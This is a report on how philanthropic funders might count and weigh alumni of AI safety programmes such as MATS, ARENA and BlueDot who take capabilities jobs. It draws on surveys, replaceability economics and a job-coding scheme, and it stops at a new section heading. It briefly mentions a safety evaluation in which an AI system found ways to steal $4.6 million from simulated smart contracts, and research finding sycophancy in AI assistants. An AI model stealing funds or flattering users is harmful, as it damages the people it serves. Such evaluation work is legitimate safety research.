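# How funders value capabilities work done by alumni of AI safety training programmes

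## The training programmes, their funders and the question they face

AI safety training programmes are fellowships, bootcamps and courses meant to bring people into work that reduces the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Philanthropic donors pay for most of them. Alumni go on to work at research nonprofits, government institutes, universities and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Some who join those companies help make AI more powerful. Donors who paid for their training in the hope of making AI safer then face the difficult task of working out how many alumni do this work, whether the programme influenced that outcome, and whether it should count against the programme at all.

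### What the programmes do

MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, is the closest of the well-known programmes to a first research job. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor and a research manager, who helps plan the work and clear obstacles. MATS pays each fellow $1,250 a week, provides another $2,000 a week for computing, and covers meals and housing. Stipend and computing come to $39,000 per fellow over the 12 weeks, excluding housing, meals and staff. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS accepts more than 80% of them. The terms vary a little by cohort. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasted 10 weeks, and MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month.

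That autumn cohort was also the first under a new schedule of three cohorts a year. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so a full year would bring in about 360 fellows. Only 631 people had taken part between late 2021 and September 2026. Most evidence about the careers of MATS alumni therefore comes from a smaller programme than the one donors now fund.

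ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. Participants work through coding exercises, mostly in pairs, for four or five weeks in a shared London office. They build a small language model from scratch, train software agents with reinforcement learning, and write tests for dangerous behaviour in existing models. They spend the last week on a project of their own. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. It received 571 applications for the May and June 2026 round, and 27 people started. Some alumni go straight on to MATS or a similar fellowship.

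BlueDot Impact requires a much smaller commitment from its students. Its free online courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time around a job. The usual part-time format has two to three hours of assigned reading a week, followed by a two-hour discussion among about eight students and a facilitator. The introductory course requires no technical background. By November 2026 the organisation had more than 10,000 alumni.

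"Alumni" includes both people who did a year of supervised research and people who did 25 hours of reading and discussion. Some were already well into their careers when they enrolled. BlueDot's students have included technical staff at frontier AI companies, and if one of them is still making models more powerful a year after the course, the course can hardly have led them into that work.

There are dozens of smaller programmes. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio*, an undated post, put the full-time AI safety workforce at about 2,000. Both figures are rough, and the first probably overstates the number of separate people, because some do more than one fellowship. In Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine programmes, 21.5%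 had done at least one other fellowship. Even if the true number is much lower, a single year's graduates are numerous enough to change the make-up of the field, and a noticeable number of people would move into capabilities work if even a small percentage of them did so.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its grants for training are part of what funders call capacity-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people working on a problem. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that makes these grants, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's grantmaking capacity on AI, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS and BlueDot are among its biggest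 grantees. The team also funds conferences, career advice, student groups and office space, so the $150 million is an upper limit on its spending on programmes like these.

The relationship with MATS began with a $250,000 grant in 2019, when the future programme was a side project of some Stanford students. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive on how unpromising it looked, with five fellows in the first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Later grants were larger. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,321,550 for the research expenses of the winter 2024–25 cohort alone. The same funder also supported ARENA in 2024 and 2025, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

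Other funders are smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications year-round and often funds individuals. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who began safety research on one of its grants in 2022, then went through MATS and founded the safety organisation Apollo Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for the South African research fellowship described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who each choose which projects to support. BlueDot, itself a training provider, also makes grants, including $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to enter the field.

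Very few people make these decisions. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient, guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Hazell says the estimate took 20 minutes, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that the group is small. If a few grantmakers at one foundation came to believe that alumni in capabilities jobs do serious harm, the programmes would have few other sources of money on that scale.

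### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work mainly aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. One example is research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which MATS features among its fellows' research, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five leading AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. They then looked for a cause in how companies train their assistants, which relies on human judgments of which answer is better. They found that people sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

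Capabilities work is done mainly to make AI systems more powerful or more efficient to build. For example, an engineer might find a way to train a large model using less precise numbers, so that each calculation takes less time and memory. The company could then train the same model for less money, or a stronger one for the same money.

Many cases are harder to classify than these two, partly because work can be sorted by its aim or by its effect. *Anonymous advice*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, leans towards effect, defining advancing capabilities as making AI systems better at some specific skills. By that definition, a researcher who trains a model to follow its users' instructions more faithfully is advancing capabilities, whatever the motive, because the model becomes more useful. This report sorts work by its main aim, which puts the same researcher in safety.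 This gives cleaner categories, but a count of alumni in capabilities jobs then leaves out whatever safety researchers contribute to capabilities by accident.

Safety and capabilities work overlap, and the skills they require overlap even more. ARENA spends a week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, including the version in which the reward comes from human ratings. Someone who can use this method to make a model more honest can also use it to make a model better at writing software. ARENA's first criterion for choosing participants is how likely they are to go into safety rather than general AI development, ["despite teaching skills applicable to both"], according to its impact report.

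MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the organisations that have hired its alumni, and staff at the first three also serve as mentors. BlueDot Impact advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community. The companies have also begun to do some of the training themselves. Anthropic runs a fellowship for safety research, and OpenAI opened a pilot of its own in September 2026. All of these companies employ people to study the risks of their models and many more people to improve the models. An alumnus can move from one group to the other without changing employer, and the company name on a CV does not show which group the person is in.

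A capabilities job can also lead to a safety job. 80,000 Hours pointed out that many of the available ways to learn enough about AI to contribute to safety involve working in roles that advance capabilities. Some alumni who work in capabilities this year may therefore move to safety later.

### Three views of the same job

People who worry about AI risk disagree about the effect of alumni taking capabilities jobs. Some think AI is already advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it and that a skilled engineer speeds it up further, so a safety grant that trained the engineer has had the opposite of its intended effect. Others see a benefit, because a person who understands the risks is now inside a company whose decisions matter, learning how the systems work and able to influence colleagues. A third group thinks there is almost no effect, because the companies have so much money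 and so many applicants that one more or one fewer alumnus barely changes what they build.

All of these views turned up in the discussion under Bergal's essay. The essay concedes that capacity-building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas to the public or empowering people who make the field worse. A reader asked how far such programmes feed people into capabilities work, a question the essay had not raised. Another reader suggested that capabilities researchers who know something about safety are probably good on balance. Bergal answered that so much interest and money now flows into AI from elsewhere that any acceleration from these programmes should be small, and that for most programmes the gain in people working on catastrophic risks would far outweigh it. Bergal's team funds the programmes, and the answer included no figures, though the critics in the thread had little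 hard data either.

The disagreement predates the current scale of funding. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it thought best informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. It chose them partly because their views were known to differ. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full, lightly edited and without names. The answers ranged from a near-total rule against advancing capabilities to the opinion that such work at a large company is probably good for the world if it builds trust between companies. Several answers in between depended on the seniority of the role or on whether the results would stay private.

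The article is undated, but a bibliography lists it as Hilton (2023), and one respondent wrote of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a model still to come. It is best read as an early statement of the positions. The survey drew 11 answers from a hand-picked group, half of whom did not reply, so it can show that some informed people held each view, but not how many. Its question is also not quite a funder's, because it concerns whether an individual should take a job, while a funder wants to know what a programme with hundreds of alumni has changed, which depends partly on the jobs they would have taken anyway.

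80,000 Hours used the answers in its guidance on working at AI companies, first published in June 2023. By the May 2024 update, events since then had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs, but Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, still summed up its view as "it's complicated".

### The steps of the estimate

A funder can't stop at "it's complicated", because the application needs an answer. The estimate breaks into five steps.

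1. **Count the cases.** How many alumni do capabilities work, as distinct from safety work at the same companies? Clay's rough figure for people at frontier companies outside the explicit safety teams was 4.5%.
2. **Find the caused share.** This is the fraction of those cases that would not have happened without the programme. An engineer who already worked at OpenAI before taking a BlueDot course adds nothing to it.
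3. **Judge the effect of each job.** Much depends on replacement, meaning the employer's hiring of someone similar if the alumnus had not taken the job. The rest depends on what the alumnus does there, and the answer may be a harm or a benefit.
4. **Net the result against safety hires.** If the jobs do harm, the funder needs an exchange rate: the number of capabilities hires whose harm would cancel the good done by one safety hire. The caused share applies on this side too, since some alumni would have found their way into safety work unaided.
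5. **Decide on the grant.** The funder can pay, refuse, or ask the programme to select and advise its participants differently, and has to compare the result with other uses of the money.

The first three steps multiply together, so a funder who is confident that any one of them is near zero needs only rough estimates of the other two. The third step also determines whether the result is positive or negative. If the average capabilities job held by an alumnus does some good, the funder has nothing to subtract in the fourth step, and a higher count strengthens the case for the grant.

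## Counting the alumni who take capabilities jobs

Published figures for the share of alumni in capabilities work range from 1.4% to roughly 10%. They differ partly because their compilers reached different alumni at different times, and partly because there is no agreement on which jobs to count.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and three respondents said they were "working/interning on AI capabilities". One described the job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third worked on start-ups meant to boost AI safety, at an incubator that the investor Entrepreneur First runs for "def/acc". The term is short for defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up technologies that protect people from attack. A funder who fears faster AI progress would probably object to the first job, want to know more about the second,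 and welcome the third.

### The hard cases

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage, so people who make pretraining faster or cheaper are doing capabilities work on almost any definition. But safety researchers also have reasons to work on pretraining, such as removing documents about biological weapons before the model learns from them. The person who wrote "alignment and pretraining" may have been doing something like that, since alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Or the job may have been split between two teams. The answer is only five words long, so we can't tell which.

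Product engineering is harder to classify. Someone who builds a chatbot's phone app or billing system doesn't make any model more powerful, but the app brings in customers, whose money helps pay for the next model. Some jobs that involve no engineering may matter more. One anonymous respondent to 80,000 Hours, listed as Expert 1, singled out raising money for an AI company and publicising its results in ways that create hype. Expert 1 thought such roles advance capabilities a great deal but teach little that a person could later use in safety work. Counting only engineers and researchers therefore misses some of the people that a funder worried about capabilities work would most want to know about, while counting everyone outside the safety teams includes them but also includes lawyers and office managers.

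The longest-running argument is about training from human feedback, a method that safety researchers developed. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one in each pair. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. The researchers wanted models that would do what people asked, and the method produced them. It also helped turn systems that only continued a piece of text into assistants that millions of people wanted to use.

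Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put this problem to Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, in the January 2026 interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Labenz suggested that training from human feedback had done more for usefulness than for safety. Kidd went further and said that "all safety work is capabilities work". Kidd compared AI to an aircraft, with capabilities researchers working on the engine and safety researchers on the steering. Once people trust the plane to land where they want to go, they board it, and then they want a faster engine. The only exception Kidd could imagine was research done in secret by a completely trusted team with vast resources, until it released the finished system. Kidd was evenly split on whether training from human feedback had advanced capabilities unnecessarily.

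Taken literally, Kidd's remark counts every alumnus, so it doesn't help to sort jobs. It makes more sense as a claim about side effects, which can be large or small. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey thought the side effect of aligning a language model was limited. Expert 6 wrote that alignment makes the model more useful but doesn't give the underlying model a much better understanding of the world, which many people see as the main source of danger. That answer dates from before GPT-4. Companies have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, so an alumnus who works on the later stages of training could be aligning a model or improving its abilities.

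Evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) raise a similar difficulty. Kidd described a project in which a MATS team and Anthropic researchers gave an AI system simulated access to real smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The system found ways to steal $4.6 million. The researchers were measuring a danger, so their work clearly belongs under safety, although a developer could use the same test to train a model to steal more effectively. The purpose is less clear for tests of general programming skill. A government institute might run one to judge whether a model is dangerous, while a training team might run the same test to choose between two versions of its next product. Both employers could advertise the job as "evaluations", so anyone classifying it needs to know who uses the results.

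Start-ups founded by alumni are a growing part of the problem. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, such as Apollo Research. Some of these start-ups sell tools for monitoring or testing AI systems, which may make customers safer but may also make them willing to use AI where they had not dared to before. Young companies also change their products when money runs short, so a founder whom a survey records under safety could be selling something different two years later.

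### Is the line worth drawing?

Some well-informed people think this kind of sorting is mostly a waste of effort. Expert 8 called the distinction between safety and capabilities "so fuzzy as to often not be useful". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, plausibly advances both, as does research on robustness, which aims to keep a model reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Expert 8 added that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later problem or persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. What counts as safety work has also changed. Interpretability and the alignment of existing models were once at the edge of the field, and Expert 8 expected several areas that now look like capabilities to be accepted as safety work too.

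Expert 2 argued more narrowly that some parts of safety are closely tied to capabilities, especially "amplification", a family of methods in which people use AI assistants to supervise a stronger AI. Expert 2 thought, without high confidence, that a complete solution would have to include these parts, and that it was therefore a mistake to advise people to stick to purer safety research.

These are good reasons for an individual not to reject a job because of its label. They are weaker for funders, and Expert 8 explicitly made an exception for them, since they should think about how their money might favour safety over capabilities or the reverse. A person choosing a job can examine it in detail, but a funder paying to train several hundred people has to work with averages. It can do this even if some jobs are hard to classify, as long as most are clearly either safety or capabilities work.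 The funder can count the clear cases and give a range for the doubtful ones.

Expert 6 offered a sharper test, which is whether the work addresses a bottleneck to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). For Expert 6, the largest category of such work was making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. This includes better model designs, better procedures for adjusting a model as it learns, lower-precision arithmetic and improved hardware. Most academic machine learning falls outside the category, as does using AI to solve practical problems. Expert 6 thought published bottleneck work was probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so".

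This test gets closer to what worries funders than the word "capabilities" does. An engineer who trains a small model to spot crop disease has made an AI system better at something, but nobody fears that this will cause a catastrophe. The test is hard to apply, though. Bottlenecks change, and a list from early 2023 would give too little weight to reinforcement learning and to AI systems that do AI research. Outsiders can also rarely tell what a given employee works on, because the companies keep their training methods secret and many technical staff share the same vague job title. The test is most useful as a follow-up question about people already known to do capabilities work.

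A commenter on Asya Bergal's essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* made the opposite complaint, that "people going into capabilities" should include some people who work on alignment. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make current models reliable, but the method stops working once models become much more capable than people. On this view, the researcher has helped the company build and sell stronger models sooner without helping it control them later. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument but knew others who did.

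Accepting that version would change the count more than any correction for missing data. In the MATS survey, 49% of respondents worked or interned on alignment or control (safeguards that hold even if an AI system has bad goals). If all of them counted as capabilities workers, the share would rise from 1.4% to about half. Few people would count them all, and counting only some would mean judging, for each research programme, whether its methods will still work on much stronger systems. Researchers disagree about that. A funder can't settle the disagreement with a survey of job titles, but can report the disputed jobs as a separate category.

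Expert 9 held that the team and the type of work matter as well as the organisation, because some companies with a bad reputation for speeding up AI have teams that care about alignment, and some that talk a great deal about safety have large capabilities teams. A simple scheme based on this advice needs six codes.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The main aim is to reduce the risk of serious harm | Testing whether a model deceives its users |
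| Mixed | The aim is safety but the method directly improves the product, or the person divides their time | Training from human feedback to make a model more honest |
| Capabilities | The main aim is to make AI more powerful or cheaper to build | Speeding up pretraining |
| Company support | The job is at a frontier AI company and fits none of the codes above | Billing software, recruitment, publicity |
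| Elsewhere | The person works outside AI safety and AI development, or has no job | A research post in another subject |
| Unknown | The available description doesn't reveal the work | "Member of technical staff" |

Counting only the jobs coded as capabilities gives a low estimate, and adding those coded as mixed or unknown gives a high one. Company support should have its own line, because a funder who shares Expert 1's worry about fundraising and hype will want to see it. Of the three MATS alumni who chose the capabilities label, one would be coded as capabilities, one as mixed and one as safety. Some people at the companies regard themselves as safety researchers but would get a different code, because a stranger reading their job description would not call them that.

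### What the surveys found

MATS sent its 2024 survey to everyone who had completed the programme between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so about 85 of roughly 157 alumni did not answer. MATS reported that 49% of respondents had jobs in alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4%, or one person, was working on capabilities.

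MATS first put the share of alumni in capabilities jobs at 7%, based on five people. It then removed two of the five after finding that they had not finished the programme within the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three had first filled in the survey in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics, so MATS printed their job descriptions but left them out of the percentages. In a correction to the analysis, MATS acknowledged that including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. It argued that this would be misleading, because several other alumni from the same cohorts had also replied late and only those in capabilities would be added.

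The objection is sound, but 1.4% is still too low. The fairest figure would include every late reply, and MATS listed only three people in capabilities among all the replies, on time or late. Even if 20 other alumni had replied late, which is more than "several" suggests, the share would be 3 out of 94, or 3.2%. The survey therefore suggests that between 3% and 4% of those who replied work in capabilities. There is also some uncertainty in the opposite direction, because MATS did not specify which of the three job descriptions came from the person who answered on time. If it was the person at the start-up incubator, the published 1.4% consists of a single job that most people would call safety work.

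If the 72 respondents were a random sample, one case among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost 0 to about 7.5%. (At a true rate of 7.5%, a sample of 72 would contain one case or none about one time in 40.) People still use the figure as though it were precise. When a reader of Bergal's essay worried about training people for capabilities work, another reader divided the 1.4%, which is one respondent, by the 49% in alignment and control jobs and concluded that three people go into capabilities for every 100 who go into safety.

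A smaller follow-up covered 18 of the 36 fellows from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort who did a further four months of research, ending in July 2024. MATS collected the information about five months later. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, another 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had no job. One person (6%) had joined a frontier AI company in a technical role outside safety. The sample is too small to estimate that rate precisely. If the true rate were 15%, a group of 18 would still contain one case or none more than one time in five.

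The follow-up is more useful for its account of how people end up in such jobs. Near the end of the extra research period, MATS asked fellows about their plans. Their second choices included technical roles in capabilities and general engineering. Many wanted to join a frontier company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier company and did so. MATS also put 6% of the group, again one person, under "upskilling in industry", outside AI safety. This may be the same person who joined the frontier company. Under that label, the job counts as preparation for a later return to safety, but five months is too soon to tell whether the person will return.

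Clay's analysis of 647 profiles covers more programmes and more people, with less detail about each. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, including those of current fellows, and some help from AI tools to judge who was still working in AI safety, and found that about 80% were. When asked about people at the frontier companies, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the total, or around 30 people, worked there outside the explicit safety teams. Clay did the analysis quickly, without a formal definition of safety work, and described the results as directional.

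The 4.5% is only a rough measure of how many alumni do capabilities work. It can include people in policy, security or communications, as well as safety researchers whose profiles give only a generic title, and it omits anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller AI company. It is also an average over very different programmes. About a third of the profiles (213) came from four programmes that mainly prepare people for policy or journalism, and few of their alumni would be candidates for a pretraining team. If none of the 30 alumni counted came from those four, the rate in the other five programmes was about 7%. If all 30 came from MATS, which supplied 218 profiles, the rate for MATS was about 14%, though this is unlikely. A funder of technical training therefore shouldn't assume that 4.5% applies to its own grantee.

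More recent statements from MATS focus on the alumni who stay in safety. MATS has repeatedly given their share as 80%, although the group it covers varies. One announcement applies the figure to alumni who graduated before 2025, while in the January 2026 interview Kidd applied it to all 446 alumni. Kidd also said that the 80% includes independent researchers living on grants, and that about 98% of alumni were employed in some way. These figures leave up to 18% of alumni working outside safety, but they don't measure how many of those work on capabilities.

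The missing number appeared in a 2026 comment on Bergal's essay. The commenter, who wrote of "our alumni" and so presumably works for MATS, said that MATS's long-run career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, then 10% are in capabilities, or about 45 of the 446 alumni. The remaining 10% would be doing something else, which fits Kidd's employment figure. The result doesn't depend much on the 80%. If only 70% were in safety, just under 9% would be in capabilities, and even if all alumni worked in one or the other, the capabilities share would be only about 11%.

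The capabilities share depends on what the commenter meant by a safety role. The comment refers to alumni who "are employed", which may exclude independent researchers. If they made up 20 of the 80 percentage points, the 8 to 1 ratio would apply to the other 60, and the capabilities share would be 7.5%. We can't check this because the comment gives no sample size, date or definitions. Even so, the ratio deserves more weight than the 1.4% because it is newer and comes from people who have access to the records and no obvious motive to make the number look worse than it is. MATS also said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the ratio comes from that research, it is much less affected by people not answering surveys.

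ARENA's report on its autumn 2025 bootcamp, ARENA 6.0, relies instead mainly on questionnaires from before the start and from the last day. By the end, 4 of the 27 participants had confirmed offers of full-time work in technical AI safety, and the other 23 were applying for such work or planning to. Those 23 reported their intentions while surrounded by people who shared them, and the MATS follow-up shows how often plans of this kind fail. They had not yet found their next job, so the figures don't imply that they went into capabilities.

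### Why the figures differ

The most obvious explanation is that some alumni are missing from the data. Those who have left safety may be less inclined to answer a safety programme's survey, or may feel awkward about it. Clay's method also misses people, because it finds only those who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. One reader suspected that people who leave the field drop the fellowship from their profiles because it means little to their new colleagues, but also pointed out that senior safety researchers might remove it to avoid messages from strangers. Clay's method therefore probably underestimates the share of alumni who leave, but this isn't certain.

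Suppose, as an illustration, that missing alumni take capabilities jobs three times as often as those in the data. Nobody has measured the real ratio. In the MATS survey, one of the 72 people who replied had taken such a job, a rate of 1.4%. Tripling that to 4.2% for the 85 who did not reply adds three or four people, which brings the total to four or five out of 157, or 2.9%. The table applies the same assumption to the other starting points.

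| Starting point | Share of alumni in the data | Rate among them | Rate among all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, one case | 46% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| MATS survey with the two late replies | 47% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Clay, if the profiles cover half of alumni | 50% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Clay, if the profiles cover a third of alumni | 33% | 4.5% | 10.5% |

The assumption roughly doubles a rate when half the alumni are missing. It brings three of the four rows close to the 10% that the 8 to 1 ratio implies, but not the published 1.4%. For that rate to reach 10%, the alumni who did not reply would have to take capabilities jobs about 12 times as often as those who did, which is hard to believe.

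How people label their own jobs adds another difference. MATS explained that alumni on the safety teams of frontier companies generally chose the alignment box, and that some of them also chose the capabilities box. The two percentages can therefore overlap, and a person who ticked both boxes may have the same duties as a colleague who ticked one but be more scrupulous about reporting them. Respondents also knew that the programme hoped they had gone into safety. A researcher whose work could fit either label had a reason to choose the more welcome answer, although the person at the start-up incubator did the opposite. Clay's method avoids this by not asking alumni to classify their own jobs, but it relies on whatever they chose to put on a public profile.

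Time since the programme may matter most. MATS ran its main survey between about six months and two and a half years after people had finished, when 21 of the 72 respondents (29%) were independent researchers. Few people do that for a whole career, because it usually depends on winning one grant after another. One respondent described the work as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Some of the 21 will have joined safety organisations since. But if only four had moved into capabilities work by 2026, the share among the original respondents would have risen from 1.4% to about 7%, even if every survey answer was accurate.

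People move in the other direction too, and a single snapshot can't show how many. Clay's data mix alumni from several years with fellows who were still in their programmes, which lowers the 4.5% figure because those fellows had hardly had time to move on to a job. A better design would record every person's job at fixed points, such as one, three and five years after the programme, so that researchers could compare each cohort with earlier ones at the same stage.

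Much of the remaining difference between the figures comes from definitions. The MATS survey counts people who chose the word "capabilities" themselves. Clay counted everyone at a few companies except those on certain teams. The commenter from MATS counted "capabilities roles" without explaining the term. A recruiter at OpenAI would be in Clay's figure but probably in neither of the others. An engineer at a small company that trains its own models could be in both MATS figures but not in Clay's.

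For a programme like MATS, a funder could reasonably start from 10% and check whether the decision would change at 3% or 15%. The low figure is the published survey result after a threefold correction for people who did not reply. The high figure is roughly the result of the same correction if the true rate among respondents was 7.5%, the highest rate that is plausible given sampling error. With about 360 fellows a year, 10% is 36 people, and the range is 11 to 54. These estimates assume that new cohorts will behave like old ones, although the programme has grown quickly and the frontier companies now hire on a different scale.

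None of these percentages applies directly to BlueDot. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so a rate of 1% would mean over 100 people in capabilities work, more than any plausible estimate for MATS. But that count would include the students who already worked at frontier companies when they enrolled.

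## Working out what the programme itself caused

When an engineer finishes MATS and joins a pretraining team, the programme has added to capabilities work only if the engineer would not have taken such a job without it and the company would not have hired someone equally good instead. The figure of about 36 MATS fellows a year in capabilities work is therefore an upper limit on what the programme added, and the true number may be far lower.

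### Would the company have hired someone else?

Philosophers and career advisers were arguing about replacement before most of these programmes existed. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity doctor, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less able doctor would have saved nine, so by taking it she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill then applies the idea to harmful jobs. An engineer at a petrochemical company worsens climate change only if the company emits more carbon dioxide than it would have with the next candidate. The same reasoning suggests that an alumnus at a frontier AI company does almost no harm, because the company has plenty of applicants.

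That conclusion assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) drops this assumption and asks how many jobs are created when one more person joins a labour market. In the standard supply-and-demand model, the answer is between zero and one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier companies together employ 10,000 researchers. If pay fell by $1,000 a year, the companies would want 30 more researchers, and 20 current researchers would leave for other work. When one more researcher looks for a job, pay has to fall by $20 a year for the number of jobs to match the number of people who want them. On average, the newcomer then adds 0.6 of a job and displaces 0.4 of a current researcher. In general, the number of jobs each newcomer adds is the companies' response to a change in pay divided by the sum of the companies'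 and researchers' responses, here 30 ÷ (30 + 20).

No company reviews its hiring over $20, but the average effect still holds. If 1,000 newcomers would add 600 jobs, then one newcomer adds 0.6 jobs in expectation, even if most add none and a few lead a company to expand a team. The example covers the whole industry because a researcher who loses a place at OpenAI may get one at Google DeepMind and displace somebody there. Todd (2012) called this chain the "Iteration Effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, and because of it, looking only at the next candidate for a single job gives the wrong answer.

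The answer is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as with medical training in Britain. It is close to one where employers hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thought that many technology and finance firms hire this way, such as the trading firm Jane Street. A reader replied that firms raise their standards as more good people enter an industry, because each one is then worth less to them, so the long-run result should be nearer to the supply-and-demand answer. In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

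80,000 Hours had helped to spread the simpler version of the replaceability argument, partly to defend jobs that might do harm, and apologised for this in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). The argument shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, so someone in a harmful job may still do a lot of harm. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, and the person who got the offer is probably better than the runner-up.

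Koehler applies these points to frontier AI companies and finds the replacement argument weak there, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. Expert 8 in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey stressed that the incentives to do capabilities work far exceed any boost from a few safety-minded people. Both can be right, because an alumnus may increase the industry's workforce by most of one job, yet the industry is so large that one job hardly matters. But Expert 8's point is about the size of the effect, not replacement. For replacement alone, Todd's range is a reasonable starting point, and Koehler's evidence favours its upper half.

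The same discount should apply to safety jobs. The 2014 analysis gives a guess that a newcomer to the charity sector adds between 0.5 and 1 job, because people who care about the work don't leave when pay dips. Safety research may once have been similar, but it now has many junior candidates for each opening. If the runner-up for a safety job was just as good, the programme that trained the person hired deserves little credit for the hire.

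The direct way to find out what a programme caused is to ask employers. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, suggested that programmes ask hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied. Safety organisations might well answer, but a frontier company has less reason to tell an outside programme about its unsuccessful candidates.

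### Pushed, diverted or unaffected

A programme can push people into capabilities work when they would otherwise have done something else. It can also divert people away from capabilities jobs they were heading for, or leave people's paths unchanged.

Any push towards capabilities work comes from the same things that make the training useful. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A pretraining team would value all of these. The programme's surroundings may matter too. One reader of MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 cohort wondered whether the programme's mentors, culture and selection produced fellows who disproportionately wanted to join the frontier companies. Such fellows mostly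 hope to join safety teams, but someone set on a particular company may accept a different team there.

Diversion is harder to detect, because the records list a diverted person as a safety researcher. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had left a machine-learning engineering job to join, and thought staying would have improved their engineering more. That person finished the programme a weaker candidate for a capabilities job. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure this was a good thing.

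Knowing what share of its alumni's capabilities work a programme caused is not enough to tell whether it raised or reduced the number of people doing that work. Suppose that 10 out of 100 alumni do capabilities work. Seven would have done so anyway and the programme pushed the other three, so it caused 30% of the cases. If five of the alumni now in safety would otherwise have gone into capabilities, there would have been 12 people in capabilities without the programme. It has therefore reduced the number by two, although anyone counting job titles would count all 10 against it. If the programme had diverted only one person, there would have been eight without it, and it would have raised the number by two.

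Replacement applies both to people a programme pushed into capabilities work and to people it diverted from that work. When a programme diverts an engineer from a pretraining team, the company fills part of the gap with somebody else. A defender of the programmes who uses replacement to excuse the first group therefore can't claim full credit for the second.

If a programme has 36 alumni a year in capabilities jobs and a caused share of 30%, it caused about 11 of them to take those jobs. If each adds 0.6 jobs, the industry gains between six and seven people. With a caused share of 10% and 0.2 jobs each, it gains less than one person, and with 50% and 0.8 it gains about 14. These totals don't yet subtract the people the programme diverted away from capabilities work. The caused shares are guesses, and the range is wide because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

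### Would they have worked in AI anyway?

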